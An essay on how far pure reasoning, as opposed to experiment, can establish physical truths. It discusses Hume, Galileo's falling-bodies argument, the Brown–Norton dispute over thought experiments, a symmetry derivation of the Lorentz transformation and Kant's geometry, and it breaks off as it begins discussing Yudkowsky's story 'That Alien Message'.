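# What pure reasoning can establish about physical reality without experiment

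## The question and the terms it needs

A person can prove Pythagoras' theorem by reasoning alone, but to find the boiling point of a new compound, somebody has to heat a sample and measure its temperature. Both seem to be knowledge about the physical world, since builders use the theorem to square corners. The dispute over what pure reasoning can establish about physical reality is largely about how much of physics is like the theorem and how much is like the boiling point.

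In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume divided truths into two kinds. He called truths such as geometric theorems "relations of ideas" and held that people discover them "by the mere operation of thought", whether or not nature contains any triangles. He called all other truths matters of fact, which can be denied without contradiction. For example, "The sun will not rise tomorrow" makes sense, and logic alone cannot refute it. The modern division is much the same. Moser (2011), in *A priori*, takes the standard examples of truths that need no sensory evidence from mathematics, and of those that do from natural science.

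Einstein (1921) argued in *Geometry and Experience* that human reason cannot fathom real things by thought alone. He wrote that the propositions of mathematics, "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". In a purely axiomatic geometry, the words "point" and "straight line" have no content beyond the axioms. A claim about bricks or steel rods requires the further assumption that solid bodies fit together the way Euclid's figures do. That assumption belongs to physics, and measurement could refute it. Einstein thought he could not have found general relativity without seeing this, because measuring rods on a rotating platform do not obey Euclid's rules (moving rods shorten along their direction of motion). The mathematician Henri Poincaré had objected that a physicist can always keep Euclid's geometry by changing the other laws, since experiments can only test geometry and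 physics together. Einstein granted this in principle but thought it unhelpful for the physics of his day. On either view, a proof establishes what follows from Euclid's axioms, but not whether a triangle of rods or the builder's corner has the proportions they imply.

### Three starting points

"Without experiment" can describe three quite different situations, and the boiling point is a good way to pull them apart.

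Hume imagined Adam on his first day, with perfect powers of reason but no experience, and argued that Adam could not have inferred from the look of water that it would drown him. If Hume is right, Adam would also have no reason to think that liquids boil, so he could not work out the boiling point of anything.

The reasoner may also have existing data, meaning observations and measurements that people have already recorded, rather than ones made to answer the present question. For example, the new compound may belong to a chemical family whose other members have published boiling points. Boiling points within such a family tend to rise as the molecules get longer, so a chemist can make a decent estimate without measuring the new compound. People disagree about how far a much better reasoner could get with the same data.

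The reasoner could instead start from known laws. Quantum mechanics governs the electrons and nuclei in the compound, so the boiling point ought to follow from its equations. Physicists call this a first-principles calculation, meaning one that uses only the basic laws, with no fitting to measurements of the system being studied. The obstacle here is mostly the difficulty of carrying out the calculation.

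People who disagree about how much thought alone can establish may be assuming different starting points, in which case their claims are compatible. Someone who denies that thought alone can teach physics may be imagining Adam, with no experience of the world, while someone who thinks a clever enough mind could work most of it out may be assuming that mind has access to a library.

### Kinds of reasoning and kinds of data

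A claim is *a priori* if a person can know or justify it without appeal to experience, beyond the experience needed to understand it. For example, we can know a priori that a body moving at a steady three metres per second covers six metres in two seconds, because this follows from what "speed" means. We need experience to know that sound covers roughly 340 metres in a second. The two kinds of claim can look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* pairs "2 + 2 = 4" with the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any liquid make four quarts. The arithmetic is true, but the claim about liquids is false because water and alcohol take up less room mixed than apart.

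A priori justification can also fail. Kant held it to be a priori that every event has a cause, and the same entry allows that he may have been justified, yet many physicists now think that some subatomic events are genuinely random. Experience can also influence a priori reasoning indirectly. The philosopher Carrie Jenkins argues that experience has shaped people's basic concepts and that such useful concepts must fit the world, so a person can learn about the world a priori by examining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to make a priori knowledge too easy, since it would let someone know a priori that foxes exist. Even if Jenkins is right, her reasoner is not in Adam's position, because that reasoner draws on past experience stored in the concepts.

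*Deduction* is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Given Newton's law of gravitation and the masses and motions of the Sun and planets, an astronomer can deduce where Uranus will be next year. *Induction* goes from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general law, and its conclusion can be false even if the data are true. For example, we infer that the next piece of copper will conduct electricity because every piece tested so far has. *Abduction* is proposing a hypothesis because it would explain the observations. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had deduced for it. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen planet was the cause, and observers soon found Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) points out that Newton's theory might instead have been false.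 That was logically possible but seemed a poor explanation, given how well the theory had done until then.

The word "abduction" has two uses. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term, used it for coming up with hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it for accepting the hypothesis that best explains the data, which they also call inference to the best explanation. A reasoner can correctly choose the best available hypothesis and still be wrong, because nobody has thought of the right one. Bas van Fraassen, a prominent critic of this kind of inference, calls the result "the best of a bad lot". This is a serious worry for anyone who hopes to get far on existing data, since people have rarely considered all the possible explanations.

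*Observation* is recording what happens without interfering, as when an astronomer logs the position of Uranus each night. (Boge (2024), in *Re-Assessing the Experiment / Observation-Divide*, calls this "field observation" to distinguish it from sensory experience and from a more technical sense of the word.) An *experiment* is a deliberate intervention that sets or isolates some variables and measures others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science*, to experiment is "to isolate, prepare, and manipulate things". J. J. Thomson was experimenting when he passed cathode rays, the beams that cross an evacuated glass tube under high voltage, through electric and magnetic fields and checked which way they bent. He concluded that the rays were streams of negatively charged particles, now called electrons.

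Philosophers disagree about whether experiments are so informative because the researcher intervenes. If they are, *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology* points out, a researcher choosing between two otherwise equal methods should always pick the one that manipulates something. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, argues that experiments are informative because of control, and that intervening is one of several ways to get it. Her main example is John Snow, who traced cholera in Victorian London to contaminated water. Snow did not assign anyone a water supply, but which supply a house had was effectively random with respect to things like class, so residents already fell into something like a treatment group and a control group. Mikhalevich argues that Snow would have learned the same thing if he had piped tainted water to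 a random sample of Londoners.

That seems right about Snow, and it means that some existing data can take the place of an experiment. But Snow needed a city whose water supply happened to be arranged in a way that made the comparison possible. A physicist who wants to know how matter behaves under conditions that have never occurred anywhere accessible can't count on finding such data.

### Hume's problem of induction

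Adam's difficulties do not end once he has some experience. Hume's better-known argument is about what anybody may conclude from experience. In his example, I conclude that the next loaf of bread will nourish me because all the bread I have eaten so far has done so. Hume asks what justifies that inference.

Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument. Inductive inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, an assumption Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognises only two kinds of argument that might support the principle.

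- A demonstrative argument, which proceeds a priori, can only establish things whose denial is a contradiction. There is no contradiction in nature changing its course. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds, looks exactly like snow, and tastes of salt or burns like fire.
- A probable argument, which proceeds from experience, would have to go: nature has been uniform up to now, so it will stay uniform. That is another inference from the past to the future, so it assumes the principle it was meant to support.

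If those are the only options, no argument supports the principle, and no chain of reasoning connects the loaves already eaten to the next one. In short, no deduction takes anyone from past cases alone to future ones. (Deduction works perfectly well if someone adds the Uniformity Principle as a premise. The trouble is where that premise comes from.)

Hume thought that custom, or habit, leads people to expect bread to nourish them, and he did not conclude that they should stop expecting it. His evidence was that people need many identical trials before they are convinced. If reason produced the expectation, one trial should convince them as well as a hundred, since the hundredth contains nothing new.

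Hume has had many replies. Kant argued that some a priori knowledge goes beyond relations of ideas and includes the concept of causation. Other philosophers seek only an a priori argument that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argue, roughly, that a law of nature is the best explanation of a long regularity, and that inferring to the best explanation is part of being rational. Their argument depends on the claim that good explanations tend to be true. Anyone who defends that claim by pointing to its past successes repeats the circularity Hume identified, so its defenders need it to be a priori, and critics can fairly ask why the world should match the explanations we consider good.

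Hume insisted that people learn laws only from experience. Mathematics can help an engineer apply the laws of motion to a machine, he wrote, but "the discovery of the law itself is owing merely to experience". The problem of induction, however, applies to new experiments as much as to old records, because a measurement is a past case as soon as somebody has made it. Both those who think existing data are enough and those who require new experiments must allow the reasoner some step that is not deductive.

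### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual way to make that step precise is to talk about probabilities and to change them by a fixed rule as data come in. The *odds* of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the data are under one hypothesis divided by how probable they are under another. Bayes' rule connects them:

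posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the data, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The derivation is short. For a hypothesis H and data D, the definition of conditional probability gives P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D), where P(H|D) means the probability of H given D. The same equation holds for a rival hypothesis R. Divide the equation for H by the equation for R, and P(D) cancels:

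P(H|D) / P(R|D) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(D|H) / P(D|R)]

So nobody has to work out how probable the data were overall, which is often the hardest number to get.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. If a patient tests positive, the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4. That is a probability of 3/7, about 43%. Counting people gives the same answer: out of 100 people, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, and 18 out of 42 is 43%. A positive result from a test with rates of 60% and 20% would be equally strong evidence, because only the ratio of the two rates matters.

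Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) illustrates this with Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about 1 person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, and a particular flexibility of the wrist is nine times as common. Together the two signs have a likelihood ratio of 90, but a patient with both still has only about a 0.6% chance of having the disease. Because the ratios multiply, four further signs, each with a ratio of 10, would raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour.

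Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. For example, ten newspapers that copied the same report count as one piece of evidence.

Some people expect so much from existing data because, by this arithmetic, many weak clues, properly combined, can overwhelm a very sceptical prior. But the rule applies only to hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, so van Fraassen's worry still applies. Data also change the odds only when the hypotheses disagree about how probable the data were. For example, every measurement to date is equally probable under "gravity follows Newton's law" and "gravity follows Newton's law until next Tuesday", so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Any preference for the first hypothesis must come from the prior, so Hume's problem becomes how to justify that prior. This example is contrived,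 but serious theories can also be underdetermined, which is the philosophers' term for when two or more incompatible theories fit all the data in hand.

### Knowing-that, know-how and the main positions

Knowing-that is knowledge of facts, which people can state in sentences, while know-how is the ability to carry out a task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a learner who watches a swimmer and comes to know that this is a way to swim can still drown when thrown into the pool.

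Some philosophers hold that people can grasp certain laws of nature by reason alone, without any data, much as they grasp a theorem. Others hold that reasoning only draws out what its premises contain, so any physics in the conclusion was already assumed. This second view is close to what Bonjour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, calls moderate empiricism, the view that a priori justification is genuine but covers only matters of definition or meaning. There is also disagreement about how much can be learned by reasoning from existing data. Some hold that what people have already recorded would be enough for a sufficiently strong reasoner. Others hold that the data that would settle the open questions mostly don't exist yet, and that the only way to get them is to build an experiment for the purpose.

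## What thought experiments and symmetry arguments can prove about nature

Philosophers who think that people can grasp some laws of nature by reason alone usually begin with Galileo's argument about falling stones. Aristotle taught that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights, so that a ten-pound stone falls ten times as fast as a one-pound stone. In *Two New Sciences*, Galileo's 1638 dialogue on mechanics, one speaker reports that he tested this and that a cannonball dropped from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres) lands less than a hand's span ahead of a musket ball. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, then says that no experiment is needed, because Aristotle's rule contradicts itself.

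1. Every falling body has a natural speed, which only a push or a resistance can change.
2. If somebody ties a slow body to a fast one, the slow one holds the fast one back and the fast one hurries the slow one along. The pair therefore falls at a speed somewhere between the two.
3. Suppose a large stone falls with a speed of 8 and a small one with a speed of 4. Tied together, they fall at less than 8.
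4. But the tied stones make up a heavier body than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule they fall at more than 8.
5. They cannot do both, so the rule is false.

Simplicio, the Aristotelian in the dialogue, is baffled because he thinks adding the small stone must add weight. Salviati answers that a stone presses on the one beneath it only if something holds the lower one up. When both fall at the same rate, neither presses on the other, just as a pursuer cannot stab a man with a lance if the man is fleeing equally fast.

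Galileo concluded that large and small bodies fall equally fast "provided they are of the same specific gravity", meaning the same density. Most philosophers leave that condition out, and Palmieri (2005) calls the version they discuss "no more than a cartoon". Galileo went on to say that bodies of any material would fall equally fast in a vacuum, but he based this on observations. In mercury, gold sinks while lead floats, yet in air a gold ball is less than four fingers ahead of a copper one after a fall of 100 cubits. The difference is smaller in thinner media, and from this he inferred, by a fairly strong induction, that it would vanish in a vacuum.

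### Brown's Platonism and Einstein's lecture

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, goes much further and claims that Galileo's argument gives us a priori knowledge of a law of nature. If H is the speed of the heavy body, L the speed of the light one and H+L the speed of the two tied together, Aristotle's rule implies both H+L > H and H+L < H, which is a contradiction. Brown thinks it is then obvious that H = L = H+L. The move from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's involved no new observation. The result is not a truth of logic either, because bodies might have fallen according to their colour, with red things falling faster than blue ones. Galileo's argument could not refute that theory, since tying two red things together does not make something redder.

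Brown also proposes how this could happen. The logician Kurt Gödel held that mathematicians can perceive, in something like the way we see, abstract objects such as sets, and that this perception can err, as eyesight can. Some philosophers, including David Armstrong and Michael Tooley, hold that a law of nature is a relation between properties and not just a regularity in events. Brown prefers Tooley's version, in which the properties exist outside space and time. If minds can perceive abstract objects, and laws are abstract objects, then minds might be able to perceive laws. Brown thinks they do so in the best thought experiments, though he does not claim that such knowledge is certain.

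Brown extends the argument from weight to any *extensive* property, meaning one whose amounts add up when bodies are joined (two 50 kg bodies make a 100 kg body, whereas two bodies at 50 degrees do not make one at 100 degrees). He argues that any theory in which bodies fall faster the more they have of such a property leads to the same contradiction. Since nobody has tested every extensive property, he takes the argument's generality as further evidence that the knowledge does not come from experience.

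Rationalists can also quote Einstein. In *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (1934), the text of his 1933 Herbert Spencer lecture at Oxford, he held it true "that pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". But in the same lecture he held, much as he had in 1921, that propositions reached by logic alone are "completely empty as regards reality".

Mathematical reasoning can help physicists find a theory without showing that it is true. Einstein thought that nobody can deduce the basic concepts of physics from observations, because Newton's mechanics and general relativity rest on quite different principles yet both agree with a large range of experience. He concluded that physicists must invent the principles, and he recommended looking for the simplest mathematics available. If spacetime is assumed to have a Riemannian metric (a rule for distances that can vary from place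 to place), the simplest laws the metric can obey are general relativity's equations for empty space, which had already accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The simplest laws for a vector field are Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism.

His third example did not hold up. He and Walther Mayer had devised mathematical objects called semivectors. Their simplest equations seemed to explain why there are two kinds of elementary particle with opposite charges and different masses. In 1934 Valentine Bargmann showed that those equations amounted to two copies of the equation Paul Dirac had already found for the electron, and Einstein dropped the idea. Einstein had used the same method to arrive at general relativity, and he could not distinguish the success from the failure using the mathematics alone.

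Einstein himself said in the lecture that experience remains the sole criterion of whether mathematics is useful to physics. Even his trust in simplicity rested on "our experience hitherto", so it was an induction from past successes, and Hume's problem applies to it. His views support the claim that thought can find the right equations, but they give little support to Brown, whose position requires thought to show that the equations are right.

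### Norton's reply

John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told as a story. Its premises include things people already know about the world, often without noticing that they know them, and reasoning can only transform that knowledge. His main evidence is that he has succeeded every time he has tried to rewrite a scientific thought experiment as an argument with explicit premises. A thought experiment that could not be rewritten this way would refute his view.

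Norton also points out that thought experiments come in contradictory pairs. A helicopter rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v* produces a lift of *mv*. If we double its radius, so that it sweeps four times the area, and halve its rate of turning, so that the air moves at *v*/2, the rotor moves 2*m* of air each second. The lift is then 2*m* × *v*/2, the same as before. If we repeat this without end, the result is an infinitely large, motionless rotor that produces lift. But a motionless rotor produces no lift at any finite size, so if we start with one and keep doubling its radius, the infinite rotor should produce none.

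On Norton's view, at least one of these arguments has a false premise or a bad step that we can look for. The obvious step to check is the move to infinity, because what is true at every finite size need not be true in the limit. Brown has to say that somebody misperceived a law, which could be true, but he offers no way to tell which perception was faulty. We know a great deal about when to distrust eyesight, such as in dim light or at a distance, but nobody has comparable knowledge about perceiving laws.

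Brown replies that rewriting a thought experiment as an argument does not show that people were reasoning that way. If somebody could reproduce all our judgements of who is bigger than whom by counting molecules, it would not follow that we count molecules. He also gives a mathematical example, a picture of stacked squares from which one can see at a glance that 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*²/2 + *n*/2. When he asks audiences of mathematicians whether the picture contains the standard proof, about half say yes and half say no.

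This seems a fair objection to Norton's account of the psychology of thought experiments. But the dispute here is over what justifies believing the conclusion, and Norton has the stronger case, because when two vivid thought experiments have conflicting conclusions, people resolve the conflict by checking the premises and steps.

### The hidden premise in Galileo's argument

If Norton is right, Galileo's conclusion must depend mostly on a premise about the world. According to El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, Norton identified this premise in 1996 as the assumption that the speed of a falling body depends on its weight alone. Norton wrote that without it, Galileo's last step looks like "a clumsy fudge". El Skaf thinks Galileo meant the thought experiment to rule out weight as a cause of different speeds, not to establish a law, and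 turned to density afterwards.

Given this premise, a short proof shows that all bodies fall at the same speed. Two identical bricks dropped side by side fall at the same speed, so if they are tied together, neither holds the other back, and the double brick falls as fast as a single one. The same is true of three bricks or a thousand, so any two weights that are whole-number multiples of some small unit fall at the same speed. Provided speed doesn't jump erratically as weight changes, this holds for all weights. If speed also depends only on weight, it holds for all bodies.

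Even the argument about falling bricks can be disputed. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) argues that people know from experience, not logic, that bricks fall the same way tied or untied. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, offers Aristotle a similar defense. Stones tied together at rest become one body and fall faster, while stones joined in mid-air remain two bodies and fall at an intermediate speed. The philosopher Simon Blackburn had asked readers to imagine a falling dumbbell whose connecting rod gets thinner until it breaks, and thought it incredible that the final break would change the speed. Schrenk agrees that this is incredible but points out that it isn't a contradiction.

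The premise about weight is a more serious problem because it is false in some ordinary cases. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, mentions a parachute made of thin gold leaf, which slows a gold nugget tied to it even though the pair weighs more than the nugget alone. *Falling Bodies* considers two hollow balls of the same size sinking in oil, where the heavier one sinks faster. Adding weight inside the heavier ball makes it sink faster still, but tying the same weight to the outside may slow it, because the oil then has more surface to drag on. So the two outcomes that Galileo found contradictory can both happen, depending on how the bodies are joined.

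These cases all involve air or oil, so a defender of the argument could restrict it to a vacuum. *A critique of one of Galileo's mental experiments* (Levinas, 2023) gives a case that also works in a vacuum. Two bodies of equal mass are near a planet with a strong negative charge. One body has three units of positive charge and the other has one. The electric pull on each is proportional to its charge, and the resulting acceleration is the pull divided by its mass. Leaving aside gravity, which adds the same amount to both accelerations, they accelerate in the ratio 3 to 1. If the bodies are tied together, the pair has four units of charge and twice the mass of either body, so its acceleration on the same scale is 4/2 = 2, between the other two. The pair has more charge than the faster body but accelerates less, which is not a contradiction because it also has more mass.

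Charge is a problem for Brown's general version. It adds up when bodies are joined, so it is an extensive property, and among bodies of equal mass, those with more charge accelerate faster. Brown could reply that he meant only theories on which one property alone determines how fast a body accelerates. That would save the argument, but only by making Norton's hidden premise explicit.

Gravity could have worked in the same way. Physicists distinguish a body's gravitational mass, *m*_G, which determines how hard gravity pulls on it, from its inertial mass, *m*_I, which determines how hard it is to accelerate. In a vacuum its acceleration is

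a = (m_G / m_I) × g

where *g* is the same for every body at a given place. Imagine a world in which the ratio *m*_G/*m*_I is 1 for lead and 0.9 for wood. Lead falls with acceleration *g* and wood with 0.9*g*, whatever their sizes. A lead ball tied to a log of the same inertial mass falls with 0.95*g*. Two logs tied together fall just like one. Aristotle's rule is false in this world, and so is the law that all bodies fall alike, but nothing in it is inconsistent. Galileo's own conclusion, with its restriction to bodies of the same density, comes through fairly well: different amounts of the same material still fall together. He claimed about as much as his argument could bear.

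Only measurement can show whether the real world is like this one. *MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) reports the most precise test up to that time. The satellite, which orbited the Earth from 2016 to 2018, carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, made of platinum and titanium alloys. Electrostatic forces held the cylinders in position, and if the two metals had fallen at different rates, they would have needed different forces to keep them there. The measured difference, as a fraction of the acceleration, was −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a statistical uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a systematic one of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is consistent with zero. In a fall of 100 metres, a difference of that size would separate the two metals by far less than the width of an atom. Early in the twentieth century, the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös and his colleagues had reached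 a precision of about five parts in a billion.

Physicists have tested whether different materials fall at the same rate partly because some proposed extensions of general relativity, including versions of string theory, contain extra particles whose forces would make the rates differ very slightly. If Galileo's argument proved that all bodies fall at the same rate, we could reject those theories without experiment.

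### Relativity without light

Symmetry arguments support the rationalist better than arguments about stones do, because their premises are more general and their conclusions are much more surprising.

Einstein built special relativity in 1905 on two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion (the relativity principle), and so is the speed of light (the light postulate). According to *A Discussion of Special Relativity* (2012), the Russian physicist Vladimir Ignatowski showed in 1910 that almost all of the theory can be derived without the light postulate. The derivation needs only school algebra.

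Suppose Anna stands on a platform while Ben passes on a train at speed *v*. When a firework goes off, Anna records its position *x* and time *t*, and Ben records *x*′ and *t*′, both measuring from the place and moment they passed each other. We want a rule that turns her numbers into his. We assume that all places and times are alike (homogeneity), all directions are alike (isotropy), and the relativity principle holds.

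Homogeneity makes the rule linear, with no squares or higher powers of *x* and *t*. The reason, as *Tests of Lorentz invariance* (2013) explains, is that the distance and time Ben measures between two events can depend only on the distance and time Anna measures between them, and not on where or when they happen. Ben's own seat is always at *x*′ = 0, and for Anna it is at *x* = *vt*. So the rule for position must be

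x′ = γ(x − vt)

where γ is some number that may depend on the speed. By isotropy it is the same for *v* and −*v*. From Ben's side, Anna is moving at −*v*, and by the relativity principle the same rule must work in reverse:

x = γ(x′ + vt′)

(This takes for granted that Ben measures the same speed for Anna as she does for him. *Can Lorentz transformations be determined by the null Michelson-Morley result?* (2017) credits Berzi and Gorini with deriving this from relativity and isotropy.) Substitute the first equation into the second and solve for *t*′:

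t′ = γ(t − Kvx), where K = (γ² − 1) / (γ²v²)

Rearranging the definition of K gives

γ = 1/√(1 − Kv²)

So far K might be different for different speeds. To rule this out, let Carla move at speed *u* relative to Ben, in the same direction. Applying the rule twice takes Anna's numbers to Carla's:

x″ = γ(u)γ(v) [(1 + K(v)uv)x − (u + v)t]

t″ = γ(u)γ(v) [(1 + K(u)uv)t − (K(u)u + K(v)v)x]

But Carla is also moving steadily relative to Anna, so these equations must have the same form as the one-step rule. In that rule, γ multiplies both *x* in the position equation and *t* in the time equation. The corresponding multipliers here must therefore be equal, which requires K(v) = K(u). Since *u* and *v* could have been any speeds, K is a single constant for the whole universe. The equations also give Carla's speed relative to Anna as (*u* + *v*)/(1 + K*uv*).

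If K = 0, then γ = 1 and *t*′ = *t*, as in Newtonian physics. All observers agree about time, and speeds simply add up.

If K is positive, all observers agree on the speed of anything moving at 1/√K, because setting *u* = 1/√K in the formula for Carla's speed gives 1/√K, whatever *v* is. This follows without any premise about light or any other signal. If K = 1/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light, the equations are the ones Einstein obtained, which physicists call the Lorentz transformation.

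If K is negative, write it as −1/*a*², where *a* is some speed. Let Ben move at 2*a* relative to Anna, and Carla at 2*a* relative to Ben. The formula gives Carla a speed of 4*a*/(1 − 4) relative to Anna, or about −1.33*a*, so two boosts forwards have sent her backwards. Worse, the number multiplying *t* in her time equation comes out at −0.6. In Carla's coordinates, Anna's clock runs in reverse and everything on Anna's platform happens after its own effects. *Limiting velocity and generalized Lorentz trasformations* (2025) rejects negative K for this reason, as incompatible with causality. (With positive K, observers can also disagree about which of two events came first, but only if the events are too far apart for anything slower than 1/√K to get from one to the other.)

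Excluding negative K is very reasonable, but it requires the further premise that causes come before their effects for every observer. Logic alone allows negative K, which gives the mathematics of ordinary four-dimensional Euclidean geometry, with time as one more direction.

That leaves one number, K, to be measured, and it must be zero or positive. Pelissetto and Testa (2015) likewise say, in *Getting the Lorentz transformations without requiring an invariant speed*, that the finite value of the invariant speed has to come from experiment. The measured speed of light gives a K of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds squared per metre squared. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, γ then differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, which helps explain why everybody took K to be zero.

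*Convergences and Divergences* (2025) disputes the conclusion, drawn by some, that Einstein's light postulate was superfluous. It argues that deriving the Lorentz transformation from symmetry avoids assuming the postulate but does not prove it. *A Discussion of Special Relativity* records a similar objection to Ignatowski's derivation, that he had to take the speed of light from electrodynamics. A recent version, *From Symmetry and Continuity to the Lorentz Transformation* (2026), also relies on the measured fact that light travels at the invariant speed.

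Even so, this is very encouraging for the rationalist. Galileo had already argued that nobody shut up in a ship's cabin could tell by experiment whether the ship was at rest or sailing steadily. A mathematician of Newton's time who took that seriously could have used pure reasoning to find the whole family of possible worlds, and to see that "time is the same for everyone" was an assumption about the value of a number. People had been making that assumption without knowing it. Nobody worked this out until five years after Einstein had reached the answer by another route. Norton can accept all of this, since the derivation is an argument from premises.

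### Where the symmetry premises come from

Listing all the premises is surprisingly hard. Dey (2017) argues in *Time Isotropy, Lorentz Transformation and Inertial Frames* that the derivation also needs a symmetry between the two directions of time, which most versions leave unstated. *From Symmetry and Continuity to the Lorentz Transformation* cites a proof by Moylan that the relativity principle alone does not guarantee that Anna and Ben measure the same speed for each other.

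The familiar premises of symmetry arguments are not truths of logic either. In Aristotle's universe, places are not alike, because heavy bodies move towards a natural place at the centre. There is also no relativity principle, because rest is different in kind from motion. People believed in this universe for many centuries, and although it was wrong, it was not inconsistent.

The premises of homogeneity and isotropy also do not hold exactly. *Limiting velocity and generalized Lorentz trasformations* reports L. A. Pars's 1921 point that they apply only where general relativity's gravitational effects are negligible. Elsewhere, the rule relating two observers' coordinates is generally not linear, so the derivation fails at its first step. Physicists have also been wrong about a symmetry that seemed just as obvious. Until the 1950s, nearly all of them assumed that the laws of nature do not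 distinguish left from right, but in 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues used radioactive cobalt to show that the weak nuclear force does.

So experience can overturn symmetry principles, and presumably it is also a large part of why we believe them. But homogeneity is an unusual empirical claim, because if the laws varied from place to place and day to day in no particular pattern, a measurement in Geneva would be no guide to Tokyo, or to Geneva next week. Homogeneity in time is close to the Uniformity Principle that Hume said no argument could support. Experimenters can test for particular violations of it, but they interpret every test by assuming that most things stay the same. This suggests Kant's idea that perhaps we don't learn such principles from experience, because we need them to learn anything from it.

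### Kant's geometry and the revisable a priori

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that there are truths of a kind Hume's two categories omit. He thought Euclid's theorems are a priori but not merely true by definition. One example he gave is that the straight line between two points is the shortest. The concept of straightness contains nothing about length, so we cannot derive the theorem by analysing the concept. We cannot learn it from experience either, because experience can show us how things are but not that they must be so, and Kant thought it obvious that geometry must be true.

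Kant argued that space is the form in which human senses present outer objects, not a feature things have independently of us. On this view, everything we can perceive must obey Euclidean geometry, much as everything looks blue through blue spectacles. We can therefore know that a builder's right-angled corner satisfies Pythagoras' theorem before anyone measures it.

In the nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky worked out geometries in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Mathematicians later showed that these are consistent if Euclid's is. This result is compatible with Kant's view of geometry, although people sometimes say it refuted him. Kant never claimed that denying Euclid was contradictory. He said explicitly that the concept of two straight lines enclosing a space contains no contradiction, but he denied that we could ever encounter such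 a figure.

General relativity undermined Kant's claim that Euclid's geometry must hold for everything we experience in space. In Einstein's theory, mass curves space, so the Earth's radius is about a millimetre and a half longer than Euclid's formula would give from its surface area. Light follows the straightest paths through spacetime, and in 1979 astronomers identified a quasar whose light reaches us along two such paths, one on either side of a galaxy. This is very nearly what Kant thought we could never experience, two straight lines enclosing a space. We can still keep Euclid's geometry, as Poincaré proposed, by adjusting the laws of physics to fit it, but it is then a choice rather than the necessary truth Kant took it to be.

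Later Kantians gave up the certainty of a priori principles but tried to keep the rest of Kant's account. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), Hans Reichenbach pointed out that Kant had used "a priori" to mean both that a principle is true for all time and that it helps to constitute the object of knowledge. The second meaning is, roughly, that the principle connects the mathematics to the world so that measurements can bear on a theory. Reichenbach thought relativity had refuted only the idea that such principles are permanent. In his view, physicists still need some of them before they can test anything, but can replace them.

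Michael Friedman revived this view in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). His standard example is Newton's law of gravitation, which is about accelerations. Nobody can say what a planet's acceleration is without a geometry, the calculus and the laws of motion, so a physicist has to accept these before testing the law. Friedman therefore considers them a priori relative to Newton's theory, although later physicists replaced several of them.

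The philosopher W. V. Quine would have disagreed. In his view we test all our beliefs against experience together, and the ones Friedman singles out are just those we would be slowest to give up. Friedman answers that Newton could not even have stated his law of gravitation without the laws of motion, so the two differ in kind. That seems right as a description of how Newton's theory is built, but it is less clear that it shows reason alone can establish anything about nature.

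In Friedman's treatment of general relativity, the constitutive principle is Einstein's equivalence principle, which identifies free fall with motion along the straightest paths in curved spacetime. Without it, the equations about curvature would not apply to planets or stones. But the equivalence principle depends on all bodies falling alike, which the MICROSCOPE satellite tested with titanium and platinum. If the two metals had fallen at different rates, physicists would have had to revise the principle, even though the theory depends on it.

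## The case that existing data hold far more than people extract

Einstein could state the equivalence principle without new measurements. Newton had already swung pendulums with bobs of different materials and found no difference in their motion. Physicists knew for more than two centuries that all bodies seem to fall alike before Einstein took it as a sign that gravity is a matter of geometry. If people can overlook that much in evidence they already have, a better reasoner might learn a great deal from existing data.

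The best-known statement of this view is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of AI. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always up or down by a factor of exactly 256. The flashes reach Earth in step, and people record them as bits.

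### What the grids reveal

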